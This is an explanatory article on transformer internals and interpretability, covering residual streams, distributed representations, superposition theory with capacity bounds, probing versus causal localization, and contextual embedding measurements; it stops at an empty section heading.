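# How dense transformers represent tokens in context, and where their capabilities are stored

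## Dense transformers, distributed representations and the idea of a labelled module

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to improve its predictions. The trained network can name the capital of Italy and write working code, although nobody programmed either ability into it.

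Where such abilities sit in a trained network depends on what we count as a part and what we accept as evidence that a part holds something. Engineers can usually locate a function more easily in a machine they built. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, has several ways of gathering such evidence, and these can give different locations in the same model.

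### One token's path through the network

The prompts "The river had burst its bank" and "The cheque had reached her bank" end with the same word in different senses. A dense transformer applies all the weights of every layer to every token, so both prompts go through the same steps.

The model first looks the token up in a table called the embedding. The result is a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and of more than ten thousand in some large ones. At this point "bank" has the same vector in both prompts, leaving aside any information about its position. That vector is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running vector for each token position, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).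 If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the update is

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h (next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies this rule layer by layer. The stream at any depth is then the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP blocks. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block. For a given input, one can fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights, leaving a scaling factor.

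An attention block consists of heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the head takes the dot product of the query at "bank" with the key at every position up to that point. It divides these scores by the square root of the head's dimension and turns them into positive weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average the values, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at "bank". In the first prompt, which unlike the second contains "river", a head may put most of its weight on that word and so carry information about rivers to the position of "bank".

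Attention is the only step at which one position can influence another. Elhage and colleagues show its importance with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an output table. This model can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The MLP block works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

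MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron. A row of W₁ determines what a neuron responds to, and a column of W₂ determines what it adds to the stream when it is active. Many newer models use a variant in which one set of values multiplies another, but the block still reads from the stream and writes back to it. Barez and colleagues summarise a common division of labour: attention mainly moves information between positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. The second half of that summary is already a claim about where knowledge is, and it needs evidence of its own.

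After the last layer, an output table called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities.

Two details of this architecture matter for any search for parts. First, many neurons share the residual stream. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of neurons that have already written to the stream is 100 times its number of dimensions. Second, an individual coordinate of the stream has no special significance. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons differ because σ acts on each of them separately, which gives researchers some reason to examine them one by one but does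 not guarantee that each has a meaning.

### Fixed weights and changing activations

The matrices in these formulas are weights, which stay the same for every prompt once training has set them. The streams, attention patterns and neuron values are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, made the same distinction for the much smaller networks of that period. In his account, connection strengths encode a system's knowledge and play the role of the program in an ordinary computer, while activation values encode the input and the results computed from it.

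Saying that a model "uses different parts" for different prompts is therefore ambiguous. The two uses of "bank" produce different activations, and a neuron that is strongly active in one prompt may be at zero in the other. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the stream, so its outgoing weights have no effect on that token. But the neuron was not selected or excluded beforehand, and its incoming weights were still used to compute the zero.

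A mixture of experts does make such a selection. This type of transformer replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small learned router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give the example of a layer where the router picks four of 128 experts. Each token then uses 3.125 percent of the experts, but a larger share of the whole model, since attention, embeddings and the router itself process every token. Mixtral 8x7B, an openly released model, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for any one token. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this is the main way production systems gain capacity without a matching rise in running costs,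 so findings about dense models do not automatically cover the systems people use most. Routing guarantees that the experts are separate pieces, but it does not determine whether they specialize in anything a person could name.

### Local and distributed codes

A network of four units, each either on (1) or off (0), could represent four objects with a local code, which gives each object its own unit, or with a distributed code, which gives each object a pattern across shared units.

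| Object | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| bicycle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| truck | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Removing the first unit erases the cat from the local code and changes nothing else. In the distributed code, all four patterns remain distinct, but each object becomes easier to confuse with another. The cat now differs from the bicycle in one unit instead of two, and the same is true of the dog and the truck.

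Because cats and dogs share the first unit, anything the network learns about cats by strengthening a connection from that unit carries over to dogs. A fifth object would need a fifth unit in the local code, but the distributed code still has two unused patterns with two units on. The distributed code becomes ambiguous when two objects are present together. A cat and a truck turn on all four units, and so do a dog and a bicycle, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs. Such confusion is rarer when few features are active at once, which makes superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, workable.

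The idea that the brain has one neuron per concept is called the "grandmother cell", a term that began as a joke (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*). But the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, who acted in the same television series.

The modern theory of distributed codes comes from connectionism, a 1980s movement that modelled thought with networks of simple units. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, modelled memory as patterns of activation over units with modifiable connections. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the standard definition in *Distributed Representations*, describing a scheme in which a pattern over many units represents each entity and each unit helps to represent many entities. They also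 concluded that an inactive pattern exists nowhere in the network, which bears directly on language models. The network keeps only the connection strengths from which it can recreate the pattern. Since each connection helps to store many patterns, it is "impossible to point to a particular place" that holds one item.

They also tested the idea in a simulation. A small network learned to link 20 three-letter strings to 20 randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, and after long training it gave the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. The middle layer had enough units to give each word its own, yet each unit came to contribute to many words. When they removed one unit, the error rate typically rose a little for several words, and no single word was lost. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of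 another word.

In a second experiment, the experimenters added noise to every connection of the middle layer, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent, and then retrained the network with a few of the words left out. Performance on the omitted words also improved, even though the pairings were random and unrelated. Hinton and colleagues regarded this recovery as characteristic of distributed storage, since a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it. How far such results extend to a transformer with billions of weights has to be tested, because the simulated network was tiny and settled on its answers through feedback between units, which a transformer layer does not have.

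Smolensky also used a thought experiment to show how a representation could depend on context. Subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee" should leave a pattern for coffee. That pattern includes features such as hot liquid and burnt odour, but also brown liquid with the curved sides and bottom of a cup. Starting from "can with coffee" or "man with coffee" gives a different result. On this account, coffee has a family of similar patterns rather than a single one, and their similarity lets the network treat them alike. Smolensky made up the features by hand, so the example illustrates a possibility but doesn't prove anything about trained networks. The two uses of "bank" raise the same issue in a transformer.

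A network with distributed representations can still have modules. Hinton and colleagues saw no conflict between such representations and the evidence that different brain regions serve different functions. They expected things as different as mental images and sentence structures to have separate modules, and two mental images to be alternative patterns within the same module. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A network could thus use largely different neurons for arithmetic and grammar without storing the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy in any one place.

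### What would count as a labelled module

Talk of a model's "fact store" or "arithmetic region" suggests a labelled module, a part that one could cut out and name, rather than just a part that matters for facts or arithmetic. Four conditions make this idea testable.

The part must be separable, meaning that an experimenter can list its neurons, heads or weights and switch them off while the rest of the model keeps running. Each block in a transformer only adds a term to a sum, so an experimenter can easily leave one out. But the later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, and the resulting errors may come from that unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of anything the part contained.

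A labelled module must also serve only one ability, so that switching it off harms that ability and spares the others. An experiment that measures only the ability of interest cannot show this. Polysemantic neurons are the obvious problem for this requirement. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that is strongly active for at least two distinct concepts, and where changing its activation alters the model's behaviour on both.

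The part must be the only one that does its job. If the model still performs well after the part is removed, either the part was not responsible or something else took over, and simply removing the part does not show which. Barez and colleagues warn of a related error, in which an analysis can find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour but miss the others.

Finally, the same part must do the same job across prompts. The neurons that retrieve a capital city for a plain question should also retrieve it when the question is paraphrased or comes in the middle of a long conversation. The natural test is to find the part with one set of prompts and check whether it does the same job on prompts with different wording.

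In the table of four objects, the cat's own unit in the local code meets all four conditions. The first unit of the distributed code fails as a module for cats, because it is also active for dogs and representing a cat also requires the second unit. It would, however, count as a module for animals. Whether a unit counts as a module depends on the job in question, so a claim to have found a module, or to have found none, is incomplete unless the job is specified. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. A set of neurons whose removal ruins arithmetic and slightly damages everything else would be well worth knowing about, even though it isn't fully a labelled module.

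### Three senses of localization

Most research on where models store knowledge makes the weaker claim that some knowledge or ability is localized, meaning that it belongs to a restricted part of the model. "Localized" has three senses here, and each requires a different kind of experiment.

Localization is representational if one can read the information from a few units. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. A linear probe computes

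p = σ(w·a + b)

where a is a vector of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ here is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe can tell true statements from false ones that it has not seen before, then the activations contain something that separates the two. To test localization, one restricts the probe to a few neurons or a single layer and checks whether the rest of the model does worse. That comparison is essential, because a probe can succeed everywhere. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the 32-layer model Chameleon-7B told the test tasks apart with perfect accuracy at every layer. Differences in the wording of the tasks may be enough to explain that, and the score gave no hint that the causal effect in the same model was concentrated at layer 5.

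Localization is causal if intervening on a few units changes the relevant behaviour. In an ablation, researchers remove or neutralise part of the model, for example by setting some neurons to zero or to their average value, and see which behaviour suffers. This tests whether the behaviour depends on that part, though the test can miss a dependence if another part compensates. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another. They might record a layer's activations while the model processes "The capital of France is", then insert them at the same place while it processes "The capital of Italy is". If the answer switches from Rome to Paris, the inserted activations carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. The experiment doesn't show where the model's knowledge of either capital came from.

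Knowledge is localized in the editable sense if updating a few weights changes it and leaves unrelated knowledge alone. This sense concerns weights, while probes and patching work on activations. A successful edit is weak evidence about where the knowledge was originally stored, because every layer adds to the same residual stream, and a changed layer near the output could in principle override what earlier layers contributed.

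Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about features by strength. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of their scale, and stronger claims need an intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that match a probe with those that influence a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and looked for the features behind its answer of "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, here one of 16,384 directions. They ranked these directions by how closely each lined up with an existing probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each.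 The two top-200 lists had only 22 directions in common.

They then ablated features by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 percent of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27 percent. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" in every case, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

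The separation is a matter of degree. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and the probe-only features 8.5 percent, a much narrower gap. The probe-only features therefore had some influence, and the result comes from one layer of one model on one task. It still shows that causal localization cannot be inferred from representational localization, because the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify which of the features it relied on would change the model's answer.

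## Theory: how a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions

A transformer layer can gain capacity at the risk of confusion, like the distributed code for four objects, but it uses directions instead of on-off patterns. A vector of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that in the vector, some of their directions have to overlap. The theory of superposition is mostly about how much overlap a layer can tolerate before its features become unreadable.

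### Features as overlapping directions

Let n features describe an input, for example "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", and let fᵢ be the value of feature i, which is zero when the feature is absent. Each feature has a direction wᵢ in a space of m dimensions, with n larger than m. The layer's activation vector is the weighted sum

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where W is the matrix whose columns are these directions. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

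wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all other features j

The first term is the wanted value and the sum is interference. Feature j adds to the interference only if it is active on this input and its direction has a nonzero dot product with wᵢ. If features are sparse, meaning each is active on a small share of inputs, most terms in the sum are zero on most inputs, however much the directions overlap.

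The assumption that activations have this form is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives several reasons to take it seriously. Arithmetic on word vectors sometimes works, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Linear features would also be easy for the network to use, because a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step.

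Overlapping directions are of little use if the features can't be recovered from them. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition of superposition that requires both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. A decoder here is any procedure that estimates the feature values from h. Much of the theory depends on which decoders one allows.

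### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, a layer stores two features in a single number, h. It gives them opposite directions, +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The next step reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | correct |
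| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | correct |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both missed |

Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. The code fails with probability p², which is one input in 10,000 for features active on 1 percent of inputs. A layer that used its one dimension for the first feature and always represented the second as absent would be wrong on one input in 100. Shi and colleagues sum the squared errors on both features and get 2p² for the shared code and p for the dedicated one, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. At 1 percent, its error is 50 times lower.

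A linear decoder does much worse with the same code. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which is roughly 1/2 instead of 1 when only the first feature is active, and roughly −1/2 instead of 0 when only the second is. This estimate explains half of the variance of f₁ however sparse the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from f₂. The ReLU decoder explains 99 percent at p = 1 percent. A linear probe could therefore get a mediocre score on a feature that the next layer can recover almost perfectly using its nonlinearity.

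Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colour to illustrate three features in two dimensions. They place red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, which gives each pair a dot product of −1/2. When only one colour is active, ReLU removes the negative interference on the other two and the readout is exact. When two are active, the point still determines the mixture, but reading it exactly takes more than a ReLU. When all three are active, the point no longer determines the colour. A medium salmon has the same h as a dark red, and white has the same h as black, so no decoder can separate either pair.

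### How much overlap is unavoidable

With many features, there is a limit to how far apart their directions can be. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two, ignoring its sign, is at least

√[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

This is the Welch bound. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, it is 0.0156, which means an angle of about 89.1 degrees. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, here 1/64, so adding more features hardly raises it. The root mean square overlap across all pairs also cannot fall below this figure, even if the overlap is concentrated in a few pairs. A code meets the bound exactly only if every pair overlaps equally. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) states that such an arrangement can exist only for up to m(m + 1)/2 features, or about 8.4 million at this width.

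With an overlap of 0.0156, a second active feature shifts the reading of the first by less than 2 percent, which is harmless. But if 100 other features are active at full strength and all shift the reading in the same direction, the interference adds up to 1.56, which is larger than the signal. If their signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.16. Much of the apparent disagreement about capacity comes from this difference between the worst case and the typical case.

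### Capacity depends on the decoder and the inputs

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved bounds on how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover, within a chosen error, every combination of up to k active features out of n. A width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. The required width grows almost with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of n. The number of features a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its width, as long as few are active at once.

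The square comes from requiring the error to stay small even in the worst case. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can cause an error of at most ε. But overlaps shrink only as 1/√m, so getting them below ε/k takes a width m of order k²/ε². Garg and colleagues showed that reading a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it doesn't help enough to avoid this. Each reading direction then only has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions that represent the other features, and the representing directions may be strongly correlated. But if the layer is too narrow, at least one feature still receives interference of the same sign from many others. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout hardly changes the limit. This is consistent with the two-feature example, in which the ReLU readout also failed on one of the four combinations.

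Sparse optimization needs much less width. Among the feature vectors that would produce h, it searches for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Results from compressed sensing, a field that studies how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, guarantee exact recovery of every combination at a width of order k log(n/k), given suitable directions. For 100 active features out of a million, k log(n/k) is about 920 and k² log n is about 138,000, ignoring constants. But a transformer's MLP block applies a matrix and a simple nonlinearity to h, and it can't run this search in one step.

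The linear readout also looks far better if it only has to work for most inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considered one fixed set of k active features and chose the directions at random. Without noise, the readout keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For a million features, 20 of them active, an error tolerance of one half and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,060 dimensions. Many language models are wider than that. This is consistent with the quadratic bound because a random code fails on some of the enormous number of possible feature combinations, even though it will very probably work for the features in any given prompt. Vompa also notes that transformers can in principle decode iteratively over several steps, so a model might pack features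 more densely than any linear readout could handle.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove both kinds of result for a readout that subtracts a threshold and applies ReLU, and that only has to identify which features are active. One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. When k features are active, interference can raise an inactive feature from 0 to k/7 and lower an active one from 1 to 1 − (k − 1)/7. A threshold is guaranteed to separate active from inactive features only if k/7 is the smaller of these two values, which is true for up to three active features. In the case they plot, six features are active, and the readout still identifies all six because positive and negative interference partly cancel.

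| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width needed, leaving out constants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every combination of k features | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | Garg and colleagues |
| One linear map, random directions | a fixed set of k features, with high probability | k log n | Vompa |
| Linear map, threshold and ReLU | every combination of k features | about k², if all overlaps are equal | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
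| Linear map, threshold and ReLU | about k features chosen at random, with high probability | k log n | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| Sparse optimization | every combination of k features | k log(n/k) | compressed sensing, in Garg and colleagues |

A layer's width alone does not limit how much information it can encode, because even a single number with unlimited precision could encode any amount. Saying that a layer of a given width can hold a certain number of features therefore means little unless we know the decoder, the permitted error, and how many features may be active at once.

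### What training finds in small networks

These proofs concern codes that mathematicians design. To find out whether training produces anything similar, Elhage and colleagues built a very small network that compresses n features into m numbers and tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wf, and the reconstruction is ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The data were artificial. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

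With five features and two dimensions, the network's solution depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, as in the two-feature example. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never used superposition, no matter how sparse the data was.

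For that linear version, the loss has roughly the form

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network the second effect always outweighs the benefit of going beyond m features. With a ReLU, negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is active, and a negative bias b can remove small positive interference as well. Sparsity makes inputs with one active feature, or none, the usual case.

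Elhage and colleagues then returned to two features in one dimension and varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, training ten networks at each setting. The networks either ignored the second feature, stored it opposite the first or gave it the whole dimension, and the outcome changed abruptly as the settings varied. Shi and colleagues describe a later replication that found a fourth outcome, in which both features are important and frequently active and the network gives them almost the same direction and confuses them. Elhage and colleagues doubted that all of their findings would carry over to real networks. They described some of the geometry as "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly a peculiarity of their model.

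Real features also tend to occur together, whereas the ones in these experiments were mostly independent. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can occupy similar directions so that each helps the network decode the other. This makes unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July" harder to decode. Overlap in a trained model may therefore reflect which features occur together in the text, and is not always a side effect of crowding.

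The pentagon has only two dimensions, whereas a layer can have thousands. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network at different widths on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at a time. All the features were equally frequent and equally important, but in narrow networks they still split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost no length. The first group grew with the width until, at a critical width, it included every feature. Superposition was present below that width too, since the networks already represented more features than they had dimensions.

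Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing two costs. Dropping a feature causes a fixed error whatever the width. Keeping it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer gets wider. The two balance at a critical width of order

E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. This is the same expression as in compressed sensing, and it comes to about 265 for their experiment before any constant factor. Below the critical width, the loss depends only weakly on width. Well above it, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m.

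When some features were more frequent than others, the critical width increased because the rarest features were the last to get a direction. If language models behave this way, which remains a conjecture, a model too narrow for its data would lack the rarest features altogether instead of storing them faintly. The analysis treats interference as random Gaussian noise, covers only simple kinds of correlation between features, and relies on experiments with only the toy network.

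### Storing features and computing with them

So far, the layer has only had to preserve features it was given, but a language model also has to produce new ones. To name the capital of France, for example, it has to activate a feature for Paris when the features for France and "capital of" are both active, which is roughly a logical AND.

Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit that computing with features takes much more width than storing them. If only a few features are active at a time, storing n of them takes a width of order log n. But a network design of fixed depth needs a width of order √(n log n) if it must be able to compute n different ANDs and deliver them to n outputs in any order, depending on its weights.

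The proof counts the bits needed to specify which of n! possible orders the network computes. The weights must carry about n log₂ n bits. A layer of width m has about m² weights, each holding a limited number of bits, so m² must be at least on the order of n log₂ n. For a million ANDs, with one square matrix and one bit per weight, the width must be at least about 4,300, whereas log₂ of a million is about 20. If recalling facts resembles this task, the number of weights limits how many facts a model can recall long before its activations become too narrow to represent the answers.

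A single function can need a much smaller network than the bound suggests, because the bound applies to a design that must be able to realise all the orders. A construction by Hänni and colleagues, described in the same survey, computes every pairwise AND of n features with about √n neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. The readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both features. Each AND therefore depends on many neurons, which it shares with many other ANDs. However, the logarithmic factors are large. In a simpler version of the construction, one such factor is about 25 billion for a million features, so these results are a poor guide to practical widths.

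It is also unclear how readily training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues follow one dispute through three papers. In the first, a network with 50 hidden neurons was trained to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It beat a baseline that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. The second paper traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. In the third, a network trained on the clean task with squared error again handled half of the features and dropped the others. The network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, with each neuron serving 10 to 12 features, only when training penalised large errors more heavily. Sparse features were evidently not enough here, and the outcome depended on the measure of error.

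The constructions also affect how we should interpret probes. Hänni and colleagues showed that a suitable MLP layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs of its inputs readable by a linear map. So a probe that detects "France and capital of" in a layer may have found a combination that the layer makes readable by accident and that the rest of the model does not use.

Overlap affects weights as well as activations. If two features have overlapping directions, a matrix that connects one to an output also weakly connects the other to it, whether or not the second connection is useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this interference a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to describing its circuits in general.

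### A proposed link to scaling laws

In language models, loss (a measure of prediction error) falls approximately as a power of model size. Liu and colleagues propose that superposition is part of the reason. They trained toy networks of the same type on up to 10,240 features with unequal frequencies, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights.

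When superposition was weak, a network represented only the most frequent features, and its loss came from the ones it left out. How quickly the loss fell as m grew therefore depended on the feature frequencies. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α − 1). When superposition was strong, every feature had a direction, and the loss came from the squared overlaps between directions, which average about 1/m. The loss then fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, though it fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

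They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row of the unembedding as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap of these rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 on the exponent.

That is near the predicted exponent of 1, although 1 falls outside the stated uncertainty. A greater weakness is that the overlaps come only from the output table, so they are weak evidence about the middle layers, where a model might retrieve facts. Liu and colleagues themselves expect another part of the loss to depend on depth. Shi and colleagues conclude that the matching exponents don't establish the mechanism, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or with feature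 statistics. If the proposal is right, a wider model improves partly because it holds the same features with less interference, which doesn't require new parts dedicated to new abilities.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, but such neurons can also occur without it. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both neurons respond to both features. The dot product of the two directions is still zero, so the features don't interfere and a linear readout recovers each one exactly. The rotation makes the neurons polysemantic by changing how the directions line up with them, but it doesn't create superposition, which depends on the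 angles between directions.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and training could preserve that arrangement. They also cite a study in which people examined the inputs that most strongly activated real neurons and random directions, and found coherent patterns about equally often for both. A list of neurons with several labels each is therefore weak evidence about how a model stores information. Demonstrating superposition requires showing that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

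The distinction matters for the idea of a labelled module. In the rotated network, removing either neuron damages both features, but an experimenter could remove one feature without damaging the other by subtracting its direction from h. In a superposed code, subtracting a direction also removes a little of every feature that overlaps with it. At an overlap of 0.0156, the loss is negligible, about 0.02 percent of the other direction's squared length. The loss can be much larger when an ability involves many features. Removing 1,000 randomly oriented directions from a 4,096-dimensional space would take away, on average, about a quarter of the squared length of every other direction. Edits to weights can interfere with one another for similar reasons.

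A layer can mathematically hold far more features than it has dimensions, and toy networks often learn such codes when features are sparse and width is limited. Applying the formulas to a language model requires knowing how many features it has, how many are active on a typical token, and which ones occur together, and nobody knows these for certain. Researchers choose the features in a toy network, but they have to estimate the feature directions in a language model, for instance with sparse autoencoders. Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts across several dimensions. The theory also treats one layer at a time, and it does not predict which layer holds a given fact or whether the fact is held in one layer or many.

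## Observation: how one token's representation changes from prompt to prompt

The simplest way to study how a model represents a token is to record its activations on different prompts without changing anything inside it. To see what these recordings can show, suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, one for finance and one for rivers, and the embedding placed "bank" at (0.5, 0.5). Attention adds (0.8, 0) in the sentence about the cheque and (0, 0.8) in the sentence about the river. A neuron in the next MLP block applies weights (1, −0.5) and a bias of −0.6 to the resulting vector, then replaces negative results with zero.

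| | Cheque sentence | River sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "bank" | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Attention adds | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| Stream after attention | (1.3, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.3) |
| Input to the neuron | 1.3 − 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.45 | 0.5 − 0.65 − 0.6 = −0.75 |
| Activation of the neuron | 0.45 | 0 |

The weights are the same in both columns. The neuron adds a vector to the residual stream in the first sentence and nothing in the second, so later layers may receive vectors that are even further apart. The axes in a real model aren't labeled in advance, so researchers have to measure how far a token's vector moves, work out what the movement corresponds to, and test whether it affects the output.

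### Early measurements on ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

Older language software gave each word one fixed vector for all its senses. ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, replaced these with contextual embeddings, which depend on the whole sentence. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector changes from sentence to sentence in the recurrent network ELMo and in 12-layer versions of the transformers BERT and GPT-2.

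The main measure was self-similarity, the cosine similarity between a word's vectors in two different contexts, averaged over all pairs of contexts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Raw self-similarity scores are misleading because the vectors of all words tend to lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, even two randomly chosen words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words in the same layer from each score.

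After this correction, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers in all three models and was almost zero in GPT-2's last layer. In every layer, the best single vector for a word explained, on average, less than 5 percent of the variance in its contextual vectors. Without the correction, the figure for GPT-2 was about 30 percent in most layers.

Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they are hardly ambiguous, so the vectors did not simply correspond to a short list of dictionary senses. Even among sentences about money, "bank" would have a different vector in each. In GPT-2, at least, words from the same sentence were no more alike than random words, so the context was not simply blending a sentence into one vector. But these measurements give only the size of the change. Self-similarity would fall whether a vector changed because of the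 word's sense, its grammatical role or the word likely to come next.

### The same token in different steps of reasoning

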